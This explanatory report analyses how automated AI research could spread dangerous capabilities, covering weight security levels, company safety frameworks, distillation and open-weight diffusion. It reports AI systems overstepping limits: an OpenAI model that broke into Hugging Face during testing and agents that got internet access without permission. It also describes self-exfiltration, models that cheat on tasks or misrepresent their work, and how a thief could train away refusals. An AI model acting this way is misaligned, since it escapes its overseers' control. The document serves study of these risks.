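# How automated AI research could spread dangerous AI capabilities: threat models, threat actors and gaps in governance

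## What the threat model claims and the terms it uses

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, such as writing code for experiments, running them, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The companies that train frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) already give a growing share of this work to their models. Much of the debate about this practice concerns how fast these companies might advance. A narrower worry is that people with harmful aims outside these companies might get hold of an AI system that can do AI research and use it to build dangerous AI that they lack the skills and staff to build today. They might also do so before laws, security and defences could adapt.

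That worry is a threat model, a computer security term for an account of who could cause harm, with what means and by what steps. It centres on a research-capable model, meaning an AI model that can do a substantial part of AI research with little human help. Threat actors are those who could cause the harm, from lone individuals to states. The feared outcome is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors.

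### Direct and indirect misuse

Someone misuses a model directly when they use its own output to cause harm, and indirectly when they use it to build or alter another AI system, which they then use in the attack. A harmless analogy is a hobbyist who wants help with chess. If she describes the position on her board to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a good move, she is using the chatbot directly. She could instead have it write a chess program, generate practice games, train a small neural network on them and repair the training code when it breaks. This use is indirect because the network then picks the moves without the chatbot.

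The difference matters for two reasons. First, a chatbot can be poor at chess and still produce a network that plays well, so testing what a model can do directly may understate what someone can do with it. Second, the usual safeguards work poorly when the help is indirect. A developer could train its chatbot to refuse every question about chess moves, but code that trains a network looks much the same whatever the network is for, and the finished network won't refuse requests unless its builder wants it to. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, included a general caution that misuse can be hard to tell from beneficial use. The distinction is probably especially hard to make in AI research, since a start-up and a threat actor would ask for much the same help.

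### Four links

The full claim is a chain, and it fails if any one link fails:

1. Access: a threat actor gains the use of a research-capable model.
2. Labour: the model replaces expertise and working hours that the actor could not otherwise find or afford.
3. Construction: the actor builds or alters a system that has dangerous abilities and no safeguards.
4. Timing: all this happens before defenders and governments respond.

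It is useful to assess the links separately because their probabilities multiply. If each of the four links has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41 percent chance. That figure is for a single actor, but many may try, and the harm occurs if any one of them succeeds.

### Access: weights, deployment and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, so developers worry about theft in a way that most software firms do not. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) explains that a person with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use all of the model's dangerous abilities. An open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download the weights, gives everyone the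 same control without a theft. A customer who pays to use a model over the internet has much less control, because the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse requests and close the account.

Developers also use their models before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when staff train and test it in closed environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company get access. The gap between the last two can be long, and OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A company's best research-capable model may therefore be accessible for months only to employees or someone who breaks in. Google DeepMind counts automating machine-learning research and building internal security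 infrastructure among its "high-risk" internal deployments.

To describe how hard breaking in would be, most developers use terms from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each. A developer at a given level can probably keep attackers of the matching class, and of every weaker class, from stealing its weights.

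| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets (OC2) | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber institutions in their standard operations (OC4) | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
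| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (OC5) | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between levels are very uneven. SL3 requires a company to withstand its own disgruntled employees, while SL5 requires it to withstand a national intelligence service that has made the theft a priority. Some companies also use levels that RAND did not define. Google DeepMind now recommends a "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It adds measures such as background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team to SL2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

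A security level in a company's document is also weaker evidence than it looks. DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, which RAND offered as guidance, not as a compliance standard. "SL3" in such a document identifies the attackers the company means to stop, but doesn't show that anyone has checked whether it can.

### From access to a working system

AI research needs skilled people, data and compute, which is the hardware and running time for training models, running them and doing experiments. A research-capable model can do the work of the skilled people, but it adds no compute and uses some itself, both to run and to carry out the experiments it proposes. Google DeepMind has included the need for compute in every version of its most serious warning since 2024. It warns that full automation of AI research would bring far more powerful capabilities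 within reach of an actor "with adequate computational resources". The company has never quantified "adequate", and a good part of the disagreement over this threat model is about how much compute an actor would need.

Two things could lower it. One is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. As methods improve, matching last year's most capable models takes less compute. The other is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. An actor may not need to build a model from scratch, since altering an open-weight model takes far less compute than training a new one.

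Construction poses a threat only if the AI that someone builds with automated research help can do dangerous things. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that spreading advanced AI to malicious actors would raise the chance of harm *if* models by then had abilities like those in its framework's other risk categories, which were biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. The severity of the threat from automated research therefore depends on that of other threats. Someone who thinks that AI will never add much to a biological attack has little reason to fear a model that helps people build AI for one.

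The threat model's claim about timing concerns how fast an actor's capabilities improve relative to defences. Defenders can use capable models too. When setting security levels for cyber capabilities, DeepMind argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the effect of a stolen model, so the benefits of stronger security probably don't outweigh its drawbacks. It does not make this argument for fully automated research. If an actor's systems keep improving, a defence that works against this month's system may not work against next month's.

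### Where the four main views part

Some people see the first step, gaining access to a research-capable model, as the dangerous one. They think the rest follows fairly easily once the wrong people have the weights, so the remedy is to guard the weights.

Others argue that dangerous capabilities could spread without any theft. In their view, automated research makes everyone's AI development cheaper, and the gains spread through published methods, open-weight releases and distillation until ordinary actors can build what only a frontier company could build before. They dispute that the access link needs a frontier model. They stress labour and construction, and doubt that guarding one company's weights would do more than delay the spread.

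Others accept most of the chain but question which actors could start it. If research takes a lot of compute, the actors best able to exploit a research-capable model are states, large companies and insiders with access to a company's own machines. A lone extremist would fail at the construction stage for lack of hardware. This view shifts attention to SL4 and SL5, and to the people who run the company, whom no security level keeps out.

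Sceptics dispute the labour link. They argue that a lack of ideas or code never held malicious actors back, and that these actors will still be limited by compute, the time experiments take and the physical side of an attack. They judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what actors could already do without it. Many also dispute the timing, arguing that defenders get the same tools and usually get them first.

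### How Google DeepMind has classified the risk

Google DeepMind's documents record this argument better than any other developer's. The company has published four versions of its framework and moved machine-learning research to a different place in each revision.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 May 2024, made machine learning R&D one of four risk domains, beside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. It defined the risk in this domain as the misuse of models that speed up AI progress, which could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. The lower of the domain's two thresholds covered a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory "or comparably accelerate other AI research groups". The framework explained that such a model could spread cutting-edge AI to malicious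 actors "by enabling their AI development in turn", which is among the plainest descriptions of indirect misuse that any company has published.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (4 February 2025) reorganised the risk categories more than it changed their substance. It listed machine-learning research under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind kept the phrase about attainment and proliferation, and added that the capability might worsen risks in other domains in the longer term. A separate, exploratory section covered deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. DeepMind also removed the mention of other research groups from the threshold, which now referred only to the overall pace of AI progress.

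Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September, moved machine-learning research back out of the misuse category. It describes this capability as a "cross-cutting risk factor" for other routes to severe harm, and as one that could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. It gives three reasons for concern about models that have the capability. They may be better able to undermine human control, developers may be tempted to deploy them more widely, and outsiders who misuse them may attain or spread other powerful models. The earlier definition covered only proliferation, which is now the last of the three reasons. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new research protocols under a heading about misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue aims their operators did not intend.

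In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind merged machine-learning research and misalignment into one domain, kept the label "cross-cutting risk factor", and removed the phrase "unsafe attainment or proliferation". It said the factor could lead to harm through misalignment, misuse and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties' incentives and that no single party intends.

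DeepMind is still concerned about theft. Since version 2.0, it has recommended the same security levels, SL3 and SL4, for the two research thresholds, and its reasons still include what a threat actor could do with the model. Both levels are higher than any it recommends for weapons or cyber capabilities. DeepMind has instead changed how it judges whether a model is safe to use.

Under the misuse heading, DeepMind requires its safeguards to pass review only when outsiders get the model. For a model that crosses a research threshold, it also requires approval for high-risk internal use. This suits a danger that may appear first among a company's own staff and systems.

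DeepMind also gives somewhat less weight than before to comparisons with rival products. When it decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it may count in the model's favour that other public models are just as capable and less well protected. This marginal-risk reasoning is missing from the corresponding list for research capabilities, where the company considers the model's own tendencies instead. The security rules still allow such comparisons, and DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level of security if that matches what others do.

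The new arrangement is less suited to assessing proliferation. Google DeepMind says it may judge a model's research ability partly by how much the company's own progress has sped up, because it does not expect other groups to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model helps a laboratory full of experts, but the threat model concerns people who have no experts. The same model could help them much more, because they have more to gain, or much less, because they cannot tell good output from bad, and acceleration at Google does not show which. Outsiders also cannot easily check the company's assessment. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the revision an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

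### How other developers word it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, calls the capability "AI self-improvement" and lists it beside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. It sets two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment; one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The main stated concern is that faster research would outpace the company's oversight and eventually its control of the system. The framework gives less attention to threat actors who build their own AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it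 was building and had begun to rewrite it. One reason was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

Anthropic used similar terms in the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force until early 2026. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one was the ability to compress roughly two years of ordinary progress into one. Both describe what happens inside a leading developer. Neither definition mentions outsiders, but Anthropic did tie the higher threshold to stronger protection against theft.

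Amazon came closest to describing this threat model. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 set a threshold at models that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models, and it identified faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack methods as the resulting harm. This is indirect misuse, but the threshold covers only full automation. A model that made a small group of mediocre engineers twice as productive would fall well short of it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, had no threshold for research automation. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so a model's skill at AI research would have counted only to the extent that it affected those risks.

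## The view that access to a research-capable model is the dangerous step

People who regard access as the dangerous step point out that a thief could use a research-capable model to make other models, including ones that find software flaws, help with biology, or do AI research better than the original. Such a model would therefore not be safe to lose even if it scored poorly on a test of biological knowledge. Stealing a model that is unusually good only at finding software flaws would give the thief an advantage in cyberattacks and not much else.

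The theft of a research-capable model could also undo the protections on other models. A company may guard its most biologically capable model well, but a group that already has a research-capable model has less reason to steal the biological one, because it could try to make its own. If that is right, the research-capable model needs better protection than any model it could help make.

### Two thresholds for research ability

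Google DeepMind follows that order, and keeps its highest recommended security for two levels of ability in machine-learning research and development (ML R&D).

| Threshold | What marks it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | SL4 |

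DeepMind reasons that anyone with unrestricted access to a model at the acceleration threshold could move on much more easily to stronger models and other dangerous capabilities. Losing the weights could then set back society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, possibly for a long time. An employee who can run the model unmonitored also has unrestricted access, even without stealing the weights.

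DeepMind gives a graver warning about full automation, which would let an actor with enough compute reach far more powerful capabilities. The company fears that there may be no effective defence against systems that keep improving and may become superhuman. It wants "exceptional security" for such a model even if that substantially hinders innovation, which it would not accept at the lower threshold. It also insists that the whole industry would have to adopt SL4. Otherwise, a thief would target whichever company guarded an equivalent model least. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relates a Financial Times report that cites two unnamed people as saying OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. If they are right, the industry still falls some way short of SL4.

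DeepMind asks only for SL2+ where a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though it says a leak of such a model could do great damage because some of these weapons are so hard to defend against. It argues that the actors who would gain most from the model's help have low or medium resources and are unlikely to manage a theft of the kind that SL3 should stop. A state weapons programme might manage such a theft, but presumably has scientists already and would gain less. For cyberattacks, DeepMind accepts that states might want the model but counts on defenders to adapt. For manipulation, it expects harm to build slowly enough for society to respond.

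These reasons don't apply well to AI research. A state with an excellent cyber agency may still be short of first-rate AI researchers, so the actors best able to steal the model could also gain a lot from it. The harm could come fast, and defenders would have to prepare for abilities that the model doesn't have yet. The argument about weapons also depends on the thief keeping what it steals. If a syndicate sells copies, or an insider posts the weights online, groups that could never have stolen the model themselves can still get it.

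### From stolen weights to a research staff

Suppose a group has obtained the weights of a research-capable model. The weights are easy to copy, so the group can run as many copies as its hardware allows and give each a different job, such as writing code for an experiment, tracing a fault or interpreting results. It can also train away the model's refusals, and no company monitors its requests. The group then uses the copies to look for better training methods, better data or cheaper ways to run the model. When they find an improvement, the group applies it and uses the improved model to look for the next improvement.

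In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. Together, the copies would do the work of a million people. They use the example to discuss races between states and loss of control over AI, but someone who stole the model's weights could also run as many copies as their chips allowed.

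That limit is very high for a frontier developer, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, one developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The calculation is a simple division. Models produce text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI alone has the compute to produce about 10 trillion of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So:

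10 trillion tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

They allow for the possibility that the number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

A cautious figure is one million, half the bottom of that range. An actor with a thousandth of the developer's compute could then run the equivalent of about 1,000 top researchers. On the central estimate, it could run 20,000. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today, but few groups outside the industry could hire even 1,000 top researchers.

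The example rests on several assumptions. The model has to work at the level of a top researcher, which current models don't do reliably. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Expert-level models have to cost about as much to run as today's. The actor has to run them as efficiently as the company does, so that a thousandth of the compute yields a thousandth of the tokens. The researchers' combined output also has to grow with their number. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

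Most importantly, the figure leaves out the compute that the researchers would need to test their ideas, because it assigns all of the actor's compute to running them. If the actor kept nine-tenths of its hardware for experiments, it would have about 100 researchers instead of 1,000.

The company whose model was stolen would still have a thousand times as many automated researchers as the thief, and it would probably stay well ahead. But the thief could do harm without overtaking the company, by building something that its victims can't defend against.

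### How the gains could compound

Chan and colleagues use a simple growth model for the loop in which each AI system helps to make the next. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software provides more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

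The available estimates, by Ho and Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average these estimates, start with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and find that each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. However, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and the calculation does not account for any shortage of compute or data.

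A thief would enter this loop with much less labour than a frontier company, and the same equation implies that this would slow its research disproportionately. Research speed depends on labour raised to the power λ, which averages about 1.4 in these estimates, so an actor with a tenth of a rival's automated researchers would improve its software about 25 times more slowly from the same starting point. Its progress would still accelerate if r were above 1, but it could need years to make improvements that the rival made in a month or two. The exponent is uncertain, and the thief could catch up faster by copying published methods. Each gain in efficiency would also let it run more researchers on its existing hardware. Even so, the equation suggests that small actors are considerably less threatening than the headcount of 1,000 implies.

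### Models that improve after they spread

If the loop works at all outside a frontier company, a leaked model could become more dangerous after the leak. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) makes this argument. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors come from both Western and Chinese institutions.

Clymer and colleagues describe two routes. Attackers could steal a company's critical AI software and use it to build stronger systems without first assembling a talented research staff. Or a model could exfiltrate itself by copying its own software out of the developer's control, then acquire resources and keep improving. They compare such models to "ticking time bombs" because they might become extremely dangerous only after months or years.

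A government could then learn little from the developer's pre-leak tests about what it would face later. Officials could reasonably conclude that the model was harmless on the day it leaked, but nobody could recall it, and outsiders might not see it improve.

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together and got internet access without permission. Self-exfiltration would require some of this behaviour. Chan and colleagues treat continuing to run outside the operator's infrastructure as a further step that more capable AI systems might take.

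Clymer and colleagues base their argument about spread on a threshold that AI crosses when AI agents can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with little compute and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. They define catastrophic capabilities as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, and little compute as anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time. Hardly any thief could get that much compute, and neither could a model running on scattered machines it had rented or hijacked. A model could therefore cross the threshold inside a large company but fail to reach catastrophic capabilities after being stolen. For the time-bomb argument to hold for small groups, improvement would have to take far less compute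 than the definition allows.

Clymer and colleagues call their accounts of rapid improvement speculative and say that AI may never cross the threshold. They also say that proliferation might strengthen defences against misuse, spread the gains from AI and make power less concentrated. They still favour caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. They want developers to be able to stop both well-resourced attackers and their own models from taking the software by the time AI reaches the threshold, and they expect this to take years of work. DeepMind also relies on its security measures to stop a model from exfiltrating itself, though it admits that RAND didn't design its security levels for this kind of risk.

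### The non-proliferation case

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI much as they treat the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. They argue that rival superpowers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but that terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so governments have to limit what those actors can do.

They propose to do this at several points. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, as they do with enriched uranium. Companies would protect their weights and research ideas, and put safeguards on the models they offer to the public. For a research-capable model, each measure would partly make up for the failure of another. Someone who stole the weights would escape the safeguards but would still need chips. Someone with chips but no weights would have to use a company's service,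 where safeguards could block their requests.

Their most persuasive point is that publicly releasing the weights of a model that can help make such weapons cannot be undone, because anyone can keep a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues think a public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons. They therefore recommend security that could stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who want to release weights on principle. They consider security against the most capable states implausible because it could take years and companies would lose much of their foreign talent. They say that in most US AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals.

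DeepMind has a higher security target, SL4, for models that can fully automate research. The lower target makes sense if a state that steals a model keeps it to itself. But that state would have to guard the weights too, because its own insiders and enemies could steal them.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international red line, for example a ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. That ban would not cover a research-capable model that knew little virology, even if someone could use it to build a model with those skills. To close this gap, governments would have to count research ability as dangerous in itself.

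### Weights without the workflow

DeepMind itself raises a serious objection to this view. It expects faster AI progress to come more from systems of several models working within a company's established processes than from any single model. Inside a company, a model may have tools for launching experiments, a large private codebase, records of what has already failed, and staff who notice when it goes wrong. Someone who steals only the weights gets none of these. DeepMind concludes that the weights alone matter less, and gives this as a reason not to recommend costlier security at the acceleration threshold.

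Current practice partly supports the objection. AI systems wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues report. In August, though, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. People were more closely involved in the rest, and a group that stole the model's weights would not gain those people's help. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Experts will catch some of this, but a group without experts could spend weeks building on a false result.

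On the other hand, an intruder or insider who can reach a model's weights may well be able to steal code and research notes too. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to protect all their critical AI software, and Hendrycks and colleagues include research ideas among the things to protect.

Much of a company's workflow is also software, which a research-capable model could help to rebuild. How much it could rebuild probably depends on how far automation has gone. If a model has only just crossed the acceleration threshold, most of its effect may come from the people and tools around it. But a model that can replace any of Google's capability research teams could presumably write its own tools and check its own experiments, and DeepMind doesn't repeat the objection at that threshold.

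Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving people outside the frontier companies a capable model, but none of the companies' internal tools, and measuring how much faster they progress.

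## The view that cheaper research spreads dangerous capabilities without any theft

Some people expect dangerous capabilities to spread mainly without theft, as automated research makes training cheaper. A capability that only a frontier company can afford this year would come within reach of mid-sized companies soon after, and of small groups some years later. Protecting a company's weights from theft would not prevent this, because other developers could train equally capable models themselves. It could happen even if the research-capable model used to cut training costs never left the company that built it.

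The threat actor also has less to do than in the theft scenario, where a thief with a research-capable model still has to do research with it. In this scenario, ordinary developers who want cheaper products and mean no harm do most of the research. The threat actor only has to wait until the resulting models are cheap enough to train or free to download.

### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out how this would work. They use "compute efficiency" for the relationship between what a developer spends on training compute and how well the resulting model performs. It improves when chips deliver more processing power per dollar, and when algorithmic efficiency rises. Every improvement has two effects:

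- **The access effect:** training a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can do it.
- **The performance effect:** the same spending buys a better model, so every actor can reach a higher level than before.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, and three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on training. The biggest spender reaches that level first. As efficiency improves, the $100 million developer reaches it too, but by then the biggest spender has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. Eventually the $1 million developer also reaches it, so all three have the dangerous ability even though the biggest spender has stayed ahead throughout. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes much the same pattern in the market, where the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable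 tasks and open models are always catching up.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the leader discovering a dangerous ability and malicious actors gaining it the "critical period". During this time, the leader can warn governments, which can then restrict the physical inputs to an attack, for example by screening DNA orders, or arrange for the leader's stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This depends on the leader noticing the ability, which it may fail to do without rigorous testing. A stronger model also does not guarantee a defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

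### How long the warning lasts

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of g every year, then:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ g^t

The table applies this to a capability that costs $100 million today. The last column gives the warning time before an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford it.

| g | Years until the cost falls to $1 million | Years until an actor with a tenth of the budget can afford it |
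|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In the last row, automation doubles the pace of research that had been running at g = 3. Two years of progress, a factor of 3 × 3, then fit into one, so g becomes 9 and every waiting time halves. The main worry about timing is that faster research brings the dangerous ability sooner and leaves less time between its first appearance and its spread.

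The formula wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of each improvement at once. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some advances to themselves, both of which lengthen the warning time.

### How uncertain g is

The examples that Pilz and colleagues collect imply quite different values of g. Some measure only the gains from better algorithms, while others measure total cost and so include savings from cheaper hardware.

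| Task and period | Change | What it measures | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | Compute fell by 97.7 percent | Algorithms | 1.7 |
| Image classification, up to 2022 | Compute halved every nine months | Algorithms | 2.5 |
| Language model at GPT-3's level, 2020–2022 | Cost fell to a tenth, by one company's claim | Algorithms and hardware | 3.2 |
| Image classifier at 93 percent accuracy, 2017–2021 | Cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 | Algorithms and hardware | 3.8 |

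At the lowest of these rates, a fall from $100 million to $1 million takes almost nine years, and at the highest it takes about three and a half. All four examples are old, and three concern image classifiers, which are much simpler than today's general-purpose models.

Newer data do not settle the matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By its figures, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) beat the original GPT-4 (March 2023) with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies a g of roughly 2.8 or more for algorithms alone. But a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was only three months older, with about an eighth of the compute. The same calculation for that pair gives a g in the thousands, which is absurd. The difference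 in compute probably reflects how the two companies train their models more than three months of general progress. Comparisons between single models therefore can't establish g reliably, and none of these figures shows what g would be if AI systems did most of the research.

### Published and leaked methods

Efficiency gains reach other developers mainly through methods, weights and model outputs. Methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. Rivals can also work backwards from a finished product. Even learning that something works helps rivals decide where to put their effort.

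Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other developers released similar models within months, some using several times less training compute.

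Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, which is roughly the position of many Chinese and open-model developers. A developer that learns of a new method must work out the details and start a new training run. This might take three months, during which the leader moves on. Leaders also copy from smaller rivals. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for research.

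### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release removes the cost of training for everyone but the developer. If a company with $100 million trains a model and publishes the weights, a threat actor with $1 million doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall to $1 million. The warning period then lasts only until the first developer releases such a model.

A company can therefore achieve little by withholding its own model if another releases one of similar ability. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, contrasts Anthropic, which warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help with weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which released the weights of an R1 version that had higher overall benchmark scores. Epoch's index puts Opus 4 very slightly ahead, and neither comparison measures help with weapons, but the two models were close in general ability.

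Companies also change their policies on releasing open models. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Forecasting how fast capabilities will spread therefore depends partly on predicting business strategy.

### Distillation

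A developer with only a customer's access can distil a stronger model by sending it a large number of prompts and training a weaker model on the responses. The weaker model learns from worked solutions that it would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. It can learn a lot from fairly little text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

Epoch AI also shows the limits of distillation. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling knowledge, and developers still need large-scale trial-and-error training to get reasoning that works across many settings. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed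 for broad, near-frontier ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

That is less reassuring about misuse than about commercial competition, because a company that wants to rival OpenAI needs a model that is good at almost everything, whereas a threat actor may need only one ability. Epoch AI finds that the savings can be much larger for narrow abilities. On one mathematics benchmark, distillation cut the compute needed by more than a factor of 100.

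Developers' disclosures suggest that distillation already happens on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the traffic concerned coding, using software tools and carrying out long multi-step tasks, all skills that automated AI research requires. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

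More accusations have followed. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between 22 April and 5 June, to Alibaba. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that US agencies have made similar accusations against six companies, while Anthropic has now accused seven.

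Anthropic itself attributed these campaigns to particular companies, and it has an interest in the attributions because it competes with those companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it supports. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't show how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

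"Without any theft" here means that nobody took any weights, although Anthropic regards what happened as illicit extraction. A company could meet SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, and still lose capabilities to people who pose as customers.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its index and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in only 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

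The true gap may be even wider. The index leaves out unreleased closed models. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this lag for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each require a particular cyber skill. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months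 earlier. The 7-month figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

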